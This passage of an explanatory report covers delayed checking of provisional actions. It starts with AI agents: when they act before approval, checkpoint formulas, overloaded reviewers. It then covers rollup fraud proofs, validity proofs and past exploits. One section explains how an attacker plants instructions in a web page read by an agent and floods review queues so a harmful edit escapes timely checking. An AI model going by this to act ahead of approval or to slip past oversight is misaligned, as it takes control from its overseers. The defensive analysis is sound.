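Waiting can also do harm. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide to the method, gives the example of climate policy, where damage may build up while governments gather evidence. An agent that finds a leaked password faces the same problem. Changing the password may break some of the shop's software, but anyone who has the password can use it while the agent waits for approval. In the formula, *c* is then very large, so acting first may be right even if the change is hard to reverse.

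Sometimes the only way to learn is to act. In Fisher and Hanemann's example, a company has to drill an offshore well to find out whether there is oil. They agree that this strengthens the case for some development, but how much depends on how many wells the company needs to drill to find out. Similarly, an agent could email five customers to see whether any complain. For many computer tasks, a trial run in a sandbox gives the same information at less risk.

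### Detection lag and work built on a mistake

The file edit had a *D* of zero because nobody used the file before the check. Suppose the agent instead edits the shop's live price list, and each minute with a wrong price does damage equal to one minute of work. With the other numbers unchanged, the check has to happen within about 117 minutes for acting first to be the better choice. If the damage per minute is ten times as large, the limit is under 12 minutes. How long an action can stay provisional therefore depends on how fast its damage grows. The undo may also expire before that limit, for example if the system deletes old backups.

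The agent may also keep working on top of its mistake. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for how often to check in that case. Suppose each step costs one minute, has a 2% chance of going wrong, and spoils every later step if it does. A perfect check costs two minutes, and if it fails, the agent goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. For a check after every *k* steps, the average cost per useful step is

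((*k* + 2) / *k*) × 0.98⁻ᵏ

Checking after every step takes 3.06 minutes per step, checking after every ten steps takes 1.47, and checking after every fifty takes 2.86. The best interval is about nine steps. As long as errors are rare, this interval grows roughly with the square root of the time a check takes, so a check that takes four times as long should happen about half as often.

In the paper's test with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and check costs of 1, 4 and 16, the formula gave the lowest-cost interval each time. The checks were perfect by design, which is realistic when a program can test the result but not when a person has to judge whether the user would have wanted it.

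After a failed check, the system has to decide how much to undo. Zhai and colleagues studied this for agents whose instructions change in the middle of a job. They prove that the system should return to the point just before the earliest conflicting action, provided that the costs of compensation and wasted work never fall as it goes further back. The system can apply this rule without estimating any costs, but it has to know which conflicting action came first, and checking only the final result may not reveal that.

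### Errors that share a cause

Adding up costs action by action works for averages, but it doesn't show whether errors are spread out or happen together. If an agent sends 100 emails and each has a separate 2% chance of being wrong, about two will be wrong, and hardly ever more than eight. If instead there is a 2% chance that the template is wrong, most batches will have no errors and a few will be wrong in every email. The average is two wrong emails in both cases, so the calculated cost is the same. But a hundred wrong emails at once may overwhelm the people who would have to apologise for them.

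*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* shows that the checkpoint formula still gives useful bounds when errors are somewhat dependent. If the chance of an error at each step stays between 1% and 5% whatever happened before, the total time with a check every ten steps is between about 1.33 and 2.00 minutes per step. These bounds don't apply when the agent misunderstands the task. An agent that thinks "dormant" means "has not logged in" will pick the telephone customers again each time it repeats the work from a checkpoint.

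The checker's misses can also share a cause. If the checker is a model that interprets "dormant" the same way, it will approve all 300 wrong deletions instead of catching 90% of them.

A shared cause makes a small sample informative. The shop could check 40 randomly chosen rows from the list of 4,000 before deleting any. Since 300 of the rows are wrong, the sample has about a 96% chance of containing at least one telephone customer, whom a checker with access to recent orders would recognise. At two minutes a row, this takes 80 minutes, while checking every row would take more than 130 hours. A sample is much less likely to catch rare mistakes. If only one row in a thousand were wrong, checking 40 rows would reveal the problem about 4% of the time.

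### When the checks fall behind

When the checker is busy, an upfront check slows the agent down but a later check doesn't, so unchecked actions can pile up. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for organisations that review AI output, calculates each period's backlog as the previous backlog plus new review work, minus the work reviewers can do in that period, with a minimum of zero. The average wait for a check is the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it.

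Suppose the shop's reviewers can do 480 minutes of checking a day and the agent creates 520. After three days a new action waits two hours for its check, which is already too long for the price list. After twenty days it waits more than a day and a half. *D* has risen for every action, even though the actions themselves have not changed.

The wait for review grows well before the reviewers reach their limit. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model a team that reviews AI work and repairs the errors it misses. In their formula, the wait is proportional to *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of the team's time in use. If nothing else changes, raising *ρ* from 80% to 95% makes the wait almost five times as long.

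Occasional long repairs make the wait longer, even when AI saves time on average. In one example, a task takes an hour by hand and 0.85 hours with AI, but 15% of the AI tasks come back for repair. Queues are longer with AI unless there is enough work to keep the manual team at least about 76% busy. Late checks could cause the same problem, since one action that is hard to undo can delay every check behind it.

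Overloaded reviewers also check less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer should skip any draft whose chance of an error is below a threshold, and the threshold rises as more work waits. Making risky drafts more common raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%. These results come from a model of rational reviewers, not observations of people, but they weaken the assumption that the miss rate *m* stays fixed while the backlog grows.

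A limit on unchecked work makes the agent stop once a certain number of its actions are awaiting a check, until some of them clear. *CASEL* includes an optional limit based on risk instead of the number of actions. The controller keeps a running total of the estimated risk from actions it has allowed to run directly, and if the next action would take the total over a budget, it passes that action up for stricter handling.

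### Someone who exploits the delay

So far *p* has been the rate at which an agent makes mistakes. An attacker can raise it, for example by planting instructions in a web page that the agent will read. For an edit that is certain to be hostile, checking first loses 8 minutes and checking later loses 15.2, even though the edit is easy to undo and does no damage before the check. The designer doesn't know which edits are hostile, so the choice depends on how far attackers can raise the average *p*. If a bad edit does 50 minutes of damage before the undo, checking first loses less time on average once just over 4% of edits are bad.

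An attacker also chooses which actions to trigger. Ordinary mistakes affect harmless files as easily as important ones, but an attacker will look for the action that does the most damage before the check, in a form that the checker tends to miss. Values of *D* and *m* measured on ordinary mistakes are therefore too low for attacks.

Attackers can lengthen the delay too. If reviewers check actions in the order they arrive, an attacker who gets the agent to make several hundred harmless edits can put a day's worth of checks ahead of one harmful edit. Checking the riskiest actions first helps, unless the harmful edit looks routine. A limit on unchecked work caps the delay, but it lets the attacker stop the agent by filling the queue.

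The safest response is to hold back valuable effects until the actions behind them have been checked. An attacker who gets the agent to change the bank details on a refund gains nothing if the refund waits in a batch until the change has been checked. Similarly, optimistic rollups make withdrawals to the main blockchain wait until the challenge window has closed.

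## Deployed systems: optimistic rollups and fraud proofs

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep and check. Each computer repeats every transaction, so the network can handle only as many as one modest machine can, and fees rise steeply when demand is high. *Optimistic and Validity Rollups* (Donno, 2022) cites a day in May 2022 when the average fee reached $200 per transaction. A rollup avoids most of this cost by executing transactions on its own computers and posting their data and results to Ethereum. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) puts the value held in the three largest optimistic rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, at over $30 billion in February 2025.

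### What a rollup posts, and why withdrawals wait

A rollup usually has an operator, called a sequencer, that collects users' transactions, orders them and posts them to Ethereum in compressed batches. At regular intervals, about once an hour on Arbitrum, someone also posts a state root, a short code computed from every balance and program on the rollup that changes if any balance does. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) explains that the root comes with no proof that it is correct.

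Checking the root requires the transactions. A checker starts from an earlier state that everyone accepts, runs the transactions again and compares the result with the root. An earlier design called Plasma posted only the root, so if an operator withheld the data behind a false root, users could not prove the fraud.

A false root does not damage the rollup's own records. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (Tas, Adler and colleagues, 2022) explains that the posted transactions determine the correct balances, so any computer that runs them gets the right result.

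A false state root does harm when someone uses it to withdraw money. Users put money into a rollup by paying it to a smart contract, a program that runs on Ethereum, and the rollup credits them with the same amount. To take the money out, they give up the credit and then show the contract that the state root includes their withdrawal. Rerunning the rollup's transactions on Ethereum would cost too much, so the contract relies on the root. If a thief posts a root that includes a $50 million withdrawal nobody was owed, and the contract accepts it, he receives money that other users deposited. He can transfer it elsewhere within a minute, and no bank can reverse the transfer.

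The contract therefore pays out a withdrawal only after a challenge window, typically about seven days, in which anyone can dispute the state root. Trading inside the rollup continues in the meantime. The state root is provisional during the window, and the withdrawal is a staged effect, held until the root becomes final.

### A dispute, step by step

Whoever posts a root locks up a bond, a deposit that they lose if the root turns out to be wrong. A challenger who has run the same transactions and got a different root posts that root with a bond of their own. Another smart contract settles the dispute. It can't repeat the whole computation either, so it requires the two sides to find the first step on which they disagree.

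The method is called bisection. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) traces its use for this purpose to a 2013 paper by Canetti and colleagues. Suppose the disputed computation has eight steps. Both sides agree on the state before step 1 and disagree on the state after step 8. The referee asks each side for the state after step 4, and the answers match, so the first disagreement comes later. The answers differ after step 6 and match after step 5. Both sides therefore started step 6 from the same state and got different results.

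The referee runs step 6 itself. If that step adds a $1,000 deposit to an account holding $200, the balance must be $1,200, so a side that answered $1,001,200 loses. Evidence like this that a posted result is wrong is called a fraud proof.

Each question halves the range, so doubling the computation adds only one question. A trillion steps need about 40 questions, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. In Cannon, Optimism's system, the search narrows to a single instruction of a simple processor, and the referee contract contains a working model of that processor.

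Bisection works only if each step always gives the same result from the same starting state. Otherwise two honest players could disagree, and the referee could not resolve the dispute by running the step itself.

The loser of a dispute forfeits the bond. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) analyses a version in which half goes to the challenger and the contract destroys the rest. If the challenger received all of it, an operator could dispute its own false root under another name and get the whole bond back.

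A challenger who is right and makes every move in time is certain to win. A cheater can get a false root accepted only if nobody checks it or by stopping the challenger's moves from reaching Ethereum.

### Why the window lasts about a week

The moves in a dispute take only a few hours in total. Almost all of the window is there in case someone blocks them.

Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and computers called validators vote on which blocks to accept. Anyone who controlled a majority of the votes could reject every block that contained a challenge. They still couldn't take money from an ordinary account, because a payment needs the owner's signature. But a rollup's contract pays out a claim if nobody challenges it in time, so they could steal the deposits by making a false claim and blocking every challenge to it.

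The remedy is a fork, in which everyone else moves to a version of the ledger that excludes the attackers. The *Stage 1 update* from L2BEAT, which monitors and rates rollups, allows about six days to notice the attack, agree on a fork, build it and switch over. It adds one day for the honest side to submit its challenge and complete the dispute, for seven days in total.

The six days are an assumption. According to notes from a call of the L2 Interop Working Group (2025), they consist of one day to detect the attack and five for the fork. Several participants doubted that a fork would go to plan, and one said it would be "catastrophic". Another thought a window meant to survive a majority attack should be much longer than a week. Participants suggested rehearsing the response to find out how long it takes.

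The minimum was still seven days at the time of that call, in November 2025. L2BEAT has since lowered it to five for rollups rated Stage 1. These have working fraud proofs, but they also have a security council, a group of people who can replace the rollup's contracts immediately. L2BEAT reasoned that users who already depend on the council face dangers more likely than a majority attack. Stage 2 rollups, which are meant to depend much less on such people, must keep the seven-day minimum.

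The five days consist of one day to get past an attacker who bribes block producers and four for network failures such as software bugs and floods of junk traffic. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, had suggested 12 hours as an upper limit for such failures, based on the worst that Ethereum had suffered, and L2BEAT multiplied that by eight to get the four days. The change covers Arbitrum One, Base, OP Mainnet (Optimism's main network), Ink and Unichain, though each can wait longer.

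Arbitrum One had already fallen below the old minimum by mistake. Its window was six days and eight hours because its settings were based on Ethereum producing a block every 13 seconds, and Ethereum had since moved to 12. Arbitrum planned to correct this in its next major upgrade but did not include the fix.

### What it costs to keep a challenge out

Without a majority of the votes, an attacker can still pay for silence. For each block, Ethereum picks one validator to choose the contents, and a challenger offers that validator a tip to include a move. The attacker can offer more to leave it out. Berger and colleagues modelled this as a contest between a defender with budget *D* and an attacker with budget *A*. The defender needs to get *N* moves into the next *T* blocks. The attacker sees each tip before answering it and can win if

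*A* ≥ *D* × (*T* − *N* + 1) / *N*

The defender's best plan is to offer *D*/*N* in every block until all *N* of her moves are included. To stop her, the attacker must match that offer in all but *N* − 1 of the blocks. The attacker therefore pays for nearly every block in the window, while the defender pays only for the moves that get through.

For Arbitrum, a week is about 50,000 blocks, and an honest defender may need to make 60 moves. If a successful attack would bring in $10 billion, the attacker could spend up to that much on bribes. The defender would then need about $200,000 a move, or $12 million in total.

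The model is fairly pessimistic, since the attacker always bids second. About 2% of validators use default software that takes the transactions with the highest tips. To keep a move out of one of their blocks, the attacker must fill the block with his own transactions, which costs about 60 times the defender's tip. Allowing for this lowers the defender's required budget to $5.6 million. Under a proposed change to Ethereum, a committee of validators could force a transaction into a block, and with a 20-member committee the defender would need less than $1 million. Three of the four authors work at Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum. The model leaves out an attacker who starts many disputes at once, which would raise the defender's costs.

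A shorter window helps the attacker because he has fewer blocks to buy. L2BEAT supports its one-day allowance with an example in which the attacker has $100 billion and the defender needs a tip of about $14 million to get a transaction included within a day. The formula gives the same amount for a single move in 7,200 blocks, but about $840 million if the defender had to make all 60 moves in that day.

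Whether the larger figure matters depends on the rollup's rules. One participant in the November 2025 call argued that only the first challenge has to get through quickly, since it could automatically extend the window to seven days. But the defender doesn't get her tips back even if she wins. L2BEAT's representative also warned that an attacker could post 1,000 false roots instead of one.

### Why watchers may stop watching

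All these calculations assume that someone notices the false root. *Looking for Attention* (2025) notes that every dispute system depends on at least one honest, attentive watcher who is ready to act. Checking costs money, and a watcher earns a reward only by catching fraud. If the threat of being caught deters all fraud, watchers earn nothing and have a reason to stop checking. Once they stop, fraud becomes profitable again. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

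Landis's model has one operator and one watcher. In one version of his example, the operator stakes $24,000, a check costs the watcher $1,000, and a successful theft brings in $576,000. A watcher who catches the operator cheating receives half the stake, $12,000.

Always checking stops the operator from cheating but loses the watcher $1,000 every time, while never checking lets the operator always cheat, so neither pattern is stable. The two sides settle where neither can gain by changing alone. With these numbers, the operator cheats one time in 12 and the watcher skips one check in 25. Checking then earns the watcher $1,000 on average, which equals its cost, and about one root in 300 is a successful theft.

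In Landis's solution, the operator cheats about 30% of the time. That can't be stable, because a watcher facing so much fraud would do better by always checking. His main conclusion still holds, since honest operation with constant checking isn't stable either.

In this model, a larger bond barely reduces theft. If the bond doubles, the operator cheats half as often, but the watcher skips more checks, about one in 13, so the rate of successful theft falls only from one root in 300 to one in 312. Halving the cost of a check would halve that rate.

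In practice, watchers have other reasons to check. Exchanges and heavy traders run their own copies of a rollup because they need its data, and they want to know that their money is safe. Landis also noted in 2023 that the dilemma had not yet become a practical problem, because the companies behind the main rollups still ran the sequencers themselves. It would matter more once strangers could run them for profit.

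He considers three remedies. The first is for Ethereum itself to check some roots at random. With the numbers above, it would have to check more than 96% of them to make cheating unprofitable, which would save almost nothing compared with checking them all.

The second is to plant errors for watchers to find. Someone has to pay the bonds forfeited for those errors, and if only a few known operators plant them, watchers might check only those operators.

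The third is to hide small rewards in the data that a watcher can find only by doing the check. This pays watchers even when no one cheats, and it works if the average reward at least covers the cost of checking. Paying them a wage is harder, because then someone has to check that they did the work. *Looking for Attention* takes a similar approach, with tests at random times that show whether watchers are paying attention.

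### Attacks that buy time

An attacker who is sure to lose may still want to hold up everyone's withdrawals, perhaps to damage a competitor or demand a ransom. The referee cannot distinguish a player who is stalling from one whose moves are being blocked, so it must allow about a week of silence before ruling against anyone. If it allowed a week for each move, a single dispute could last most of a year. Most systems therefore use something like a chess clock, which gives each side a little over a week in total for all its moves. This limits a dispute between two players to about two weeks.

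An attacker can get round the limit by posing as many players, each with a different false root. Canetti and colleagues had suggested two ways to handle this. If the referee eliminates the players one at a time, the delay grows with every false identity. If the honest player has to fight them all at once, the delay stays short, but an honest player with less money than the attacker may not be able to afford the bonds, fees and computing power.

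If a system takes the shortcut of letting false roots eliminate each other, an attacker might post the true root and then lose on purpose by giving wrong answers during bisection. Newer systems prevent this by making each player commit at the start to a code that covers every state in the computation, not only the last. Every later answer has to fit that code, so nobody can lose on purpose while defending a true claim. Honest strangers can then share the work of defending it without trusting each other.

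Arbitrum put BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay) into service on 12 February 2025. BoLD runs all disputes at once, so the total delay is at most one extra challenge window, but the honest side needs more money. According to Nehab and colleagues, it must be able to put up at least 13.4% of what the attacker is willing to lose. They give 51% for Optimism's system, which also runs disputes in parallel but requires a bond for every move.

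*Dave*, a design proposed by Nehab and colleagues, accepts a longer delay so that a player with little money can win. The referee sorts the surviving claims into small groups and matches each claim against every other claim in its group. A claim that loses a round gets a mark against it but stays in. To make an honest player miss a deadline, an attacker has to block that player's moves for a set time, such as a day, and the design assumes that nobody can block moves for more than a week in all. If the set time is a day, censorship can account for only about seven missed deadlines, so the referee removes a claim that has run out of time in about seven rounds.

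The honest player's costs and the delay grow only logarithmically with the attacker's spending. With groups of eight, Nehab and colleagues calculate that a dispute against 16 false claims could last 17 days, and one against 4 billion could last 29. If the attacker also blocks moves for a full week, these disputes could last 29 and 47 days. Theft is much harder under this design, but a determined attacker can delay withdrawals for longer than under BoLD.

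These comparisons come from people at the company Cartesi who designed one of the competing systems. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, finds weaknesses in Optimism's system, in BoLD and in PRT, Cartesi's earlier design. Defending PRT also took little money, but a well-funded attacker could delay withdrawals for months.

### What has happened in use

Optimism's *Permissionless Fault Proofs and Stage 1 Arrive to the OP Stack* (June 2024) announced that anyone could now challenge a withdrawal on its main network. The security council kept the power to intervene.

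About two months later, Optimism switched back to a single trusted proposer after three outside audits found serious flaws in the dispute system. One of the audits, an open contest run by Code4rena (2024), found five high-severity and 11 medium-severity flaws in 1,847 lines of code. In *Upgrade Proposal #10*, Mofi set out the repairs on behalf of OP Labs, which develops much of Optimism's software. One flaw let an attacker defeat a correct root by submitting a computation that ran one block too far. Another let a player skip the waiting period for checking large pieces of data and so feed false data to the referee. Either flaw could have led a dispute to punish the honest side or accept a wrong answer.

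Mofi wrote that nobody had exploited the flaws and that users' money was never at risk, because the Optimism Foundation could cancel a faulty dispute or bring back the trusted proposer. This was the developer's own assessment, and some members of Optimism's community questioned parts of it. A commenter on *Upgrade Proposal #10* noted that the auditors had rated one flaw critical, while OP Labs rated it high. Another objected that OP Labs planned no outside audit of the repairs. A third argued that if the system often has to fall back on trusted people, its safety depends on them rather than on the fraud proofs.

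The switch also cancelled every pending withdrawal, including honest ones, so their owners had to start the wait again. Someone who had begun a withdrawal six days before the repair would wait 13 days in total. OP Labs planned to reopen the system to everyone with the repair in September 2024, and L2BEAT now lists OP Mainnet as a Stage 1 rollup.

Base, the rollup run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, introduced fault proofs on 30 October 2024, according to *Base Ships Fault Proofs In Bid For Stage 1 Decentralization* (Haig, 2024). Base has since described a newer system in which secure hardware attests to a root and a cryptographic proof can overturn it.

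Optimism's *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* describes two later flaws, both caused by transactions too large for Ethereum to check in a dispute. To exploit them, an attacker would have had to post about 300 ETH (Ethereum's currency) in bonds and play a dispute to the last step. Optimism expected its monitoring to spot the bad result during the delay that follows every dispute, when the operators can still cancel it, in which case the attacker loses the bonds. In January 2026 an audit found flaws in a backup proof system, and Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* (2026) reports that every affected operator had installed the fix before it became public.

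Optimism says it designs its safeguards on the assumption that the fraud-proof system contains bugs. None of these disclosures describes a challenge that stopped a real theft. Auditors found the flaws, no thief is known to have used them first, and people with special powers could step in. The record is therefore better evidence for those safeguards than for fraud proofs against a determined attacker.

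### Paying users before the window closes

Few users want to wait a week to withdraw their money. Suppose a trader has $10,000 on a rollup and wants it on Ethereum today. A liquidity provider, a person or company that keeps money on both, can pay her on Ethereum immediately, minus a fee, in exchange for her $10,000 on the rollup. The provider can then make the slow withdrawal itself.

The provider can do this because it doesn't need the state root. Tas and colleagues explain that anyone can rebuild the rollup's current state from the transactions posted to Ethereum, without trusting the sequencer. A provider that runs its own copy can therefore confirm, long before the window closes, that the trader's $10,000 exists. Only the contract has to wait, because it can't rebuild the state itself.

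The provider still takes some risk. If a false root gets through and drains the contract, the provider's own withdrawal may go unpaid, so it has a good reason to watch for fraud and challenge it. Delays can also cost it money. When Optimism reset pending withdrawals in 2024, a provider waiting on them would have had its money locked up for up to another week.

Most of the fee pays for tying up money. At 10% annual interest, locking up $10,000 costs about $19 for seven days and less than $3 for one day. In the November 2025 call, one participant estimated that supporting fast withdrawals takes about $30 million in reserves on a chain with a seven-day wait, and would take about $4 million with a one-day wait. Providers can also offset transfers in opposite directions, so they need the slow withdrawal only for the difference. A shorter window therefore saves the most when many people are leaving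 a rollup at once. It would help professional traders less, because they move money several times a day and told the group they would need a wait of only hours.

People who don't use a provider often choose a bridge, a service that moves money between blockchains. Some bridges depend on a small group of trusted key-holders and give users a substitute token for the original asset. Supporters of a shorter window argued on the call that the seven-day rule pushes people towards these bridges and so can leave users less safe, though it is meant to protect them. L2BEAT encourages optimistic rollups to move to validity proofs. These are cryptographic proofs supplied with each result, so Ethereum can check it without waiting for someone to object.

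## Deployed systems: validity rollups and mixed designs

A validity rollup's contract rejects any state root submitted without a valid proof, so a false root can't become final just because nobody disputed it. Honest users also don't have to lock up bonds to defend the true root. The scheme helps only if checking the proof takes far less work than rerunning the transactions.

### From transactions to a proof

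The prover, the computer that makes the proof, first runs the transactions and records every step in a table. *Unaligned Incentives* explains that each row holds the contents of a simple processor after one step. Equations called constraints tie each row to the next. For example, if a step adds a $1,000 deposit to an account, the new balance minus the old one must equal 1,000. A table with a wrong step breaks at least one constraint.

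Checking every constraint would take as long as rerunning the transactions. The prover therefore turns the table into polynomials, formulas whose curves pass through the table's numbers, and the constraints become a claim that two curves are identical. Two different curves built from a million-row table can meet at only a few million points, so comparing them at one point chosen at random from 10³⁸ exposes a false table almost every time. The prover has to commit to its curves before it receives the point. The contract does only a little arithmetic, which hardly grows as the computation gets longer.

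Most people call these zero-knowledge proofs, or ZK proofs, because the same methods can hide the data behind a claim. Rollups use them mainly because they take little computation to check. In early versions, developers had to write constraints by hand for each kind of computation. A zkVM (zero-knowledge virtual machine) has one set of constraints for a general-purpose processor, so it can prove the result of any program written for that processor.

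### Proving times and costs

Making a proof is much harder than checking it. Proofs for rollup blocks once took hours, according to *Base Adds ZK Proofs to Base Azul with SP1*, an announcement by Succinct, which sells proving software. In 2025, *Unaligned Incentives* measured an earlier Succinct program on 100 Ethereum blocks, using one A100 graphics processor (GPU). The average block took 319 seconds and cost $0.45 to prove, and the slowest took 600 seconds. At Ethereum's usual rate of about 15 transactions a second, the average cost is about a quarter of a cent per transaction.

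The average block had about 290 million processor steps. An ordinary computer would run them in roughly a tenth of a second, so proving the block took about 3,000 times as long as running it.

By 2026 the vendor Succinct claimed to prove 99.7% of Ethereum blocks in under 12 seconds, the time Ethereum takes to produce one. It used 16 newer GPUs, so each of those blocks took up to 192 seconds of GPU time. Most of the gain since 2025 therefore probably comes from running more chips at once. Succinct's announcement doesn't give a cost per block.

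A rollup that proves everything has to pay for every block, whereas an optimistic rollup pays for a dispute only when someone starts one. Base makes a block every two seconds. If each cost as much to prove as the average Ethereum block did in 2025, proving them all would cost about $19,000 a day. This is only a rough indication of scale, because Base's blocks differ in size from Ethereum's and proving has become cheaper.

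### Results in seconds, withdrawals later

A customer who pays a shop on a validity rollup sees the payment in the next block, long before a proof exists. In May 2025, ZKsync Era produced a block every second, Linea every two seconds and Scroll every three. Until the payment is posted to Ethereum, she is relying on the sequencer, which could still leave it out. Once it is posted, anyone who has the transactions can work out her balance, as on an optimistic rollup.

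The contract on Ethereum pays out a withdrawal only after the sequencer has filled a batch, the prover has proved it, and the contract has verified the proof. Part of the verification cost is the same however many transactions a batch holds, so operators save money by collecting more transactions first, which makes withdrawals take longer.

Validity rollups therefore stage withdrawals too, but they release them when an upfront check passes instead of when a challenge window closes.

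### When the proof system is wrong

A mistake in the constraints, or in the code that checks the proof, can make the contract accept a false root immediately. A rollup that relies on the proof alone has no later check to catch the error.

*Unfaithful Claims* (2026), by the security firm OtterSec, describes one such mistake, which the firm found in six proof systems (Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64). The mistake concerns the random point. A contract cannot send the prover a random number and wait for a reply, so both sides calculate the point by hashing the numbers the prover has committed to. A hash is a short code that changes unpredictably if its input changes at all, so if the prover alters one of those numbers, the point changes and the altered number no longer fits.

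All six systems left some numbers out of the hash. Suppose a cheat claims a false balance, and the last check comes down to 7*v* + 30 = 100, where *v* is a supporting number that he supplies. The 7 and the 30 depend on the random point, which comes from the hash. He solves the equation, submits *v* = 10 and passes. If the hash had included *v*, choosing 10 would have changed the 7 and the 30, and he would have had to start again. The real equations use enormous numbers, and some of the systems require solving several at once, but OtterSec showed that a cheat could get proofs of impossible statements accepted, such as a claim to have a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians have shown does not exist.

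Each fix took a line or two of code. Four of the teams made it within a week of hearing about the problem, but Ceno's took about four months. OtterSec describes no thefts. Ordinary tests miss this mistake because they run an honest prover, and random errors almost never satisfy the equations. Research papers make the mistake more likely because they usually describe a live exchange in which the checker picks the random numbers, leaving programmers to work out what belongs in the hash.

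ZKsync's *Incident Report* describes a flaw in a rollup that was already in use. ZKsync divides each proof among several circuits, or separate sets of constraints, and a final circuit checks that their inputs and outputs match. One circuit carried a running total from step to step but left it out of the summary that the final circuit compared. A dishonest operator could have swapped the total partway through and made invalid cryptographic data pass as valid. An outside firm had audited the code. Someone reported the flaw on 27 July 2025, and ZKsync installed the repair on 1 August. No money was lost.

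ZKsync had a second defence, a three-hour delay before each batch becomes final. During the delay, anyone can rerun the transactions and compare the results. If they differ, a security council can freeze the contracts for between 12 hours and seven days. Three hours would not have been enough to repair the proof system, which took five days, but it is enough to stop payments if someone is watching. As in an optimistic rollup, this protection depends on people checking the batches, and they have less reason to check a batch that already has a valid proof.

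A correct proof protects a rollup only if the surrounding code acts on the same data that the proof covers. Aztec Connect, a validity rollup that its developer Aztec Labs had retired, lost about $2.19 million on 14 June 2026 because of a mismatch between the two. According to BlockSec, a security company, the proof covered every transaction in a batch, but the code that settled deposits on Ethereum processed only as many transactions as the submitted data specified. The attacker placed fake deposits after that point in the batch, so the rollup credited them but the contract never collected the money. He then withdrew the balances. Blockaid, another security company, found that he submitted all 14 batches used in the attack in a single Ethereum transaction.

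Aztec Labs noticed the first theft within four minutes, according to Rekt's *Aztec Connect*, but the money was already gone and the company could not pause or change the contract. Within four days, a thief took about $2.17 million from another retired Aztec product, The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* reported. Aztec Labs had no control over that contract either, so noticing the first theft did not help protect it.

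Thieves have also exploited a mistake in a system's setup. Some proof systems need a one-time setup before they open, and anyone can forge proofs if the developers leave out part of it. In February 2026, a thief took about $5,000 from Veil, a private payment service whose developers had skipped a step. zkSecurity's *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* (2026) calls this the first known malicious attack on a live ZK system. Days later, one of the firm's researchers found the same error in a much larger system, the lottery Foom, and moved about $500,000 to safety.

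zkSecurity, which sells audits, wrote in May 2026 that nobody had yet stolen a million dollars by attacking a live ZK system. The Aztec Connect theft came less than six weeks later, although the fault there was in the settlement code and the cryptography worked. The known losses are small beside the billions of dollars in rollups. They don't show how many flaws remain, since the six that OtterSec found could have stayed hidden until someone looked for them.

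### Making proofs expensive to produce

An attacker who can't forge a proof may still be able to delay one, because proving an operation can take far more work than its gas charge reflects. Gas is the unit Ethereum uses to charge for operations, based on the work of running them. *Unaligned Incentives* found that a typical operation took about 370 processor steps per unit of gas to prove, but MODEXP, which raises a large number to a power and takes the remainder, took nearly 3,000.

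The paper then compared blocks filled entirely with expensive operations to ordinary blocks. The pairings in the table below are operations that contracts use to verify some kinds of proof.

| Block | Processor steps (millions) | Proving time (seconds) | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Ethereum block | 290 | 319 | $0.45 |
| Full of pairings | 1,905 | 3,966 | $5.58 |
| Full of MODEXP | 26,640 | 30,575 (estimate) | $43.06 (estimate) |

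The prover crashed after nearly three hours on the MODEXP block, so the paper used the number of steps to estimate that the full proof would have taken eight and a half hours. It put the rollup's loss at $42 a block, after counting $0.80 in fees. But at the gas price and exchange rate it assumed, the fees would have been almost $9, which cuts the loss to about $34 and would have made a pairing block profitable. The fees don't affect the delay, though more GPUs would shorten it.

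This attack delays withdrawals but doesn't let anyone steal deposits. ZKsync Era reduced the risk by charging for operations according to how hard they are to prove, but this broke some programs that assume Ethereum's prices. Polygon's zkEVM, another validity rollup, charged users the actual proving cost, so they couldn't know the fee in advance. Ethereum has since raised the price of MODEXP and limited the size of its inputs. Base (2026) said in *Introducing Base Azul* that it would adopt both changes, so the same attack should now cost more.

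### Base's mixed design

According to *Multiproofs on Base*, Base left the optimistic design because a dispute could take dozens of transactions and require hundreds of ETH in bonds, and because the referee contract was hard to maintain. Base's Azul upgrade replaced the interactive dispute with two kinds of proof.

One proof comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a computer that runs a program and signs the result. Base uses Amazon's version, called Nitro Enclaves. The enclave reruns a stretch of transactions and signs the resulting root with a key that never leaves it. This takes little computation, but anyone who relies on the signature must trust Amazon. The other is a ZK proof, which anyone can produce using Succinct's zkVM, SP1.

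A proposal covers 600 blocks, or 20 minutes of activity, and needs at least one of the two proofs. Normally a proposer gets a signature from the enclave and posts the root to Ethereum with a bond of 0.05 ETH. Base's *Proof System*, the specification for Azul, set a wait of seven days with either proof alone and one day with both. Beryl, the upgrade after Azul, cut the single-proof wait to five days and kept the two-proof wait at one day, according to Base's *Faster Withdrawals*.

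If the enclave signs a false root, anyone can overrule it with a ZK proof. The proposal contains a root for every 30 blocks, so a challenger has to disprove only one minute of activity. If the challenge stands until the window closes, the challenger receives the bond. Two contradictory ZK proofs show that the ZK system is broken. L2BEAT's *Base Chain* explains that the contract then permanently shuts off that verifier for every proposal. The same rule applies to contradictory enclave signatures.

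When both proofs support a root, an attacker has to defeat two systems within one day, rather than one system within five days. This protection is strongest when the systems fail for different reasons. If both ran a program with the same error, both proofs could support the same wrong root.

Reports differ on when Azul started, but the best date is 28 May 2026. Base's *Overview* of the upgrade, which specifies when the network's software switches over, gives an activation time of 18:00 UTC that day. Bankless' *Base Deploys Its Azul Upgrade on Mainnet* (2026), a news item published the same day, reported that the upgrade had just gone live. Base had first aimed for 13 May. The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization* reported that the proofs were running by 21 May. L2BEAT lists them under 26 May, which may refer to the contracts on Ethereum.

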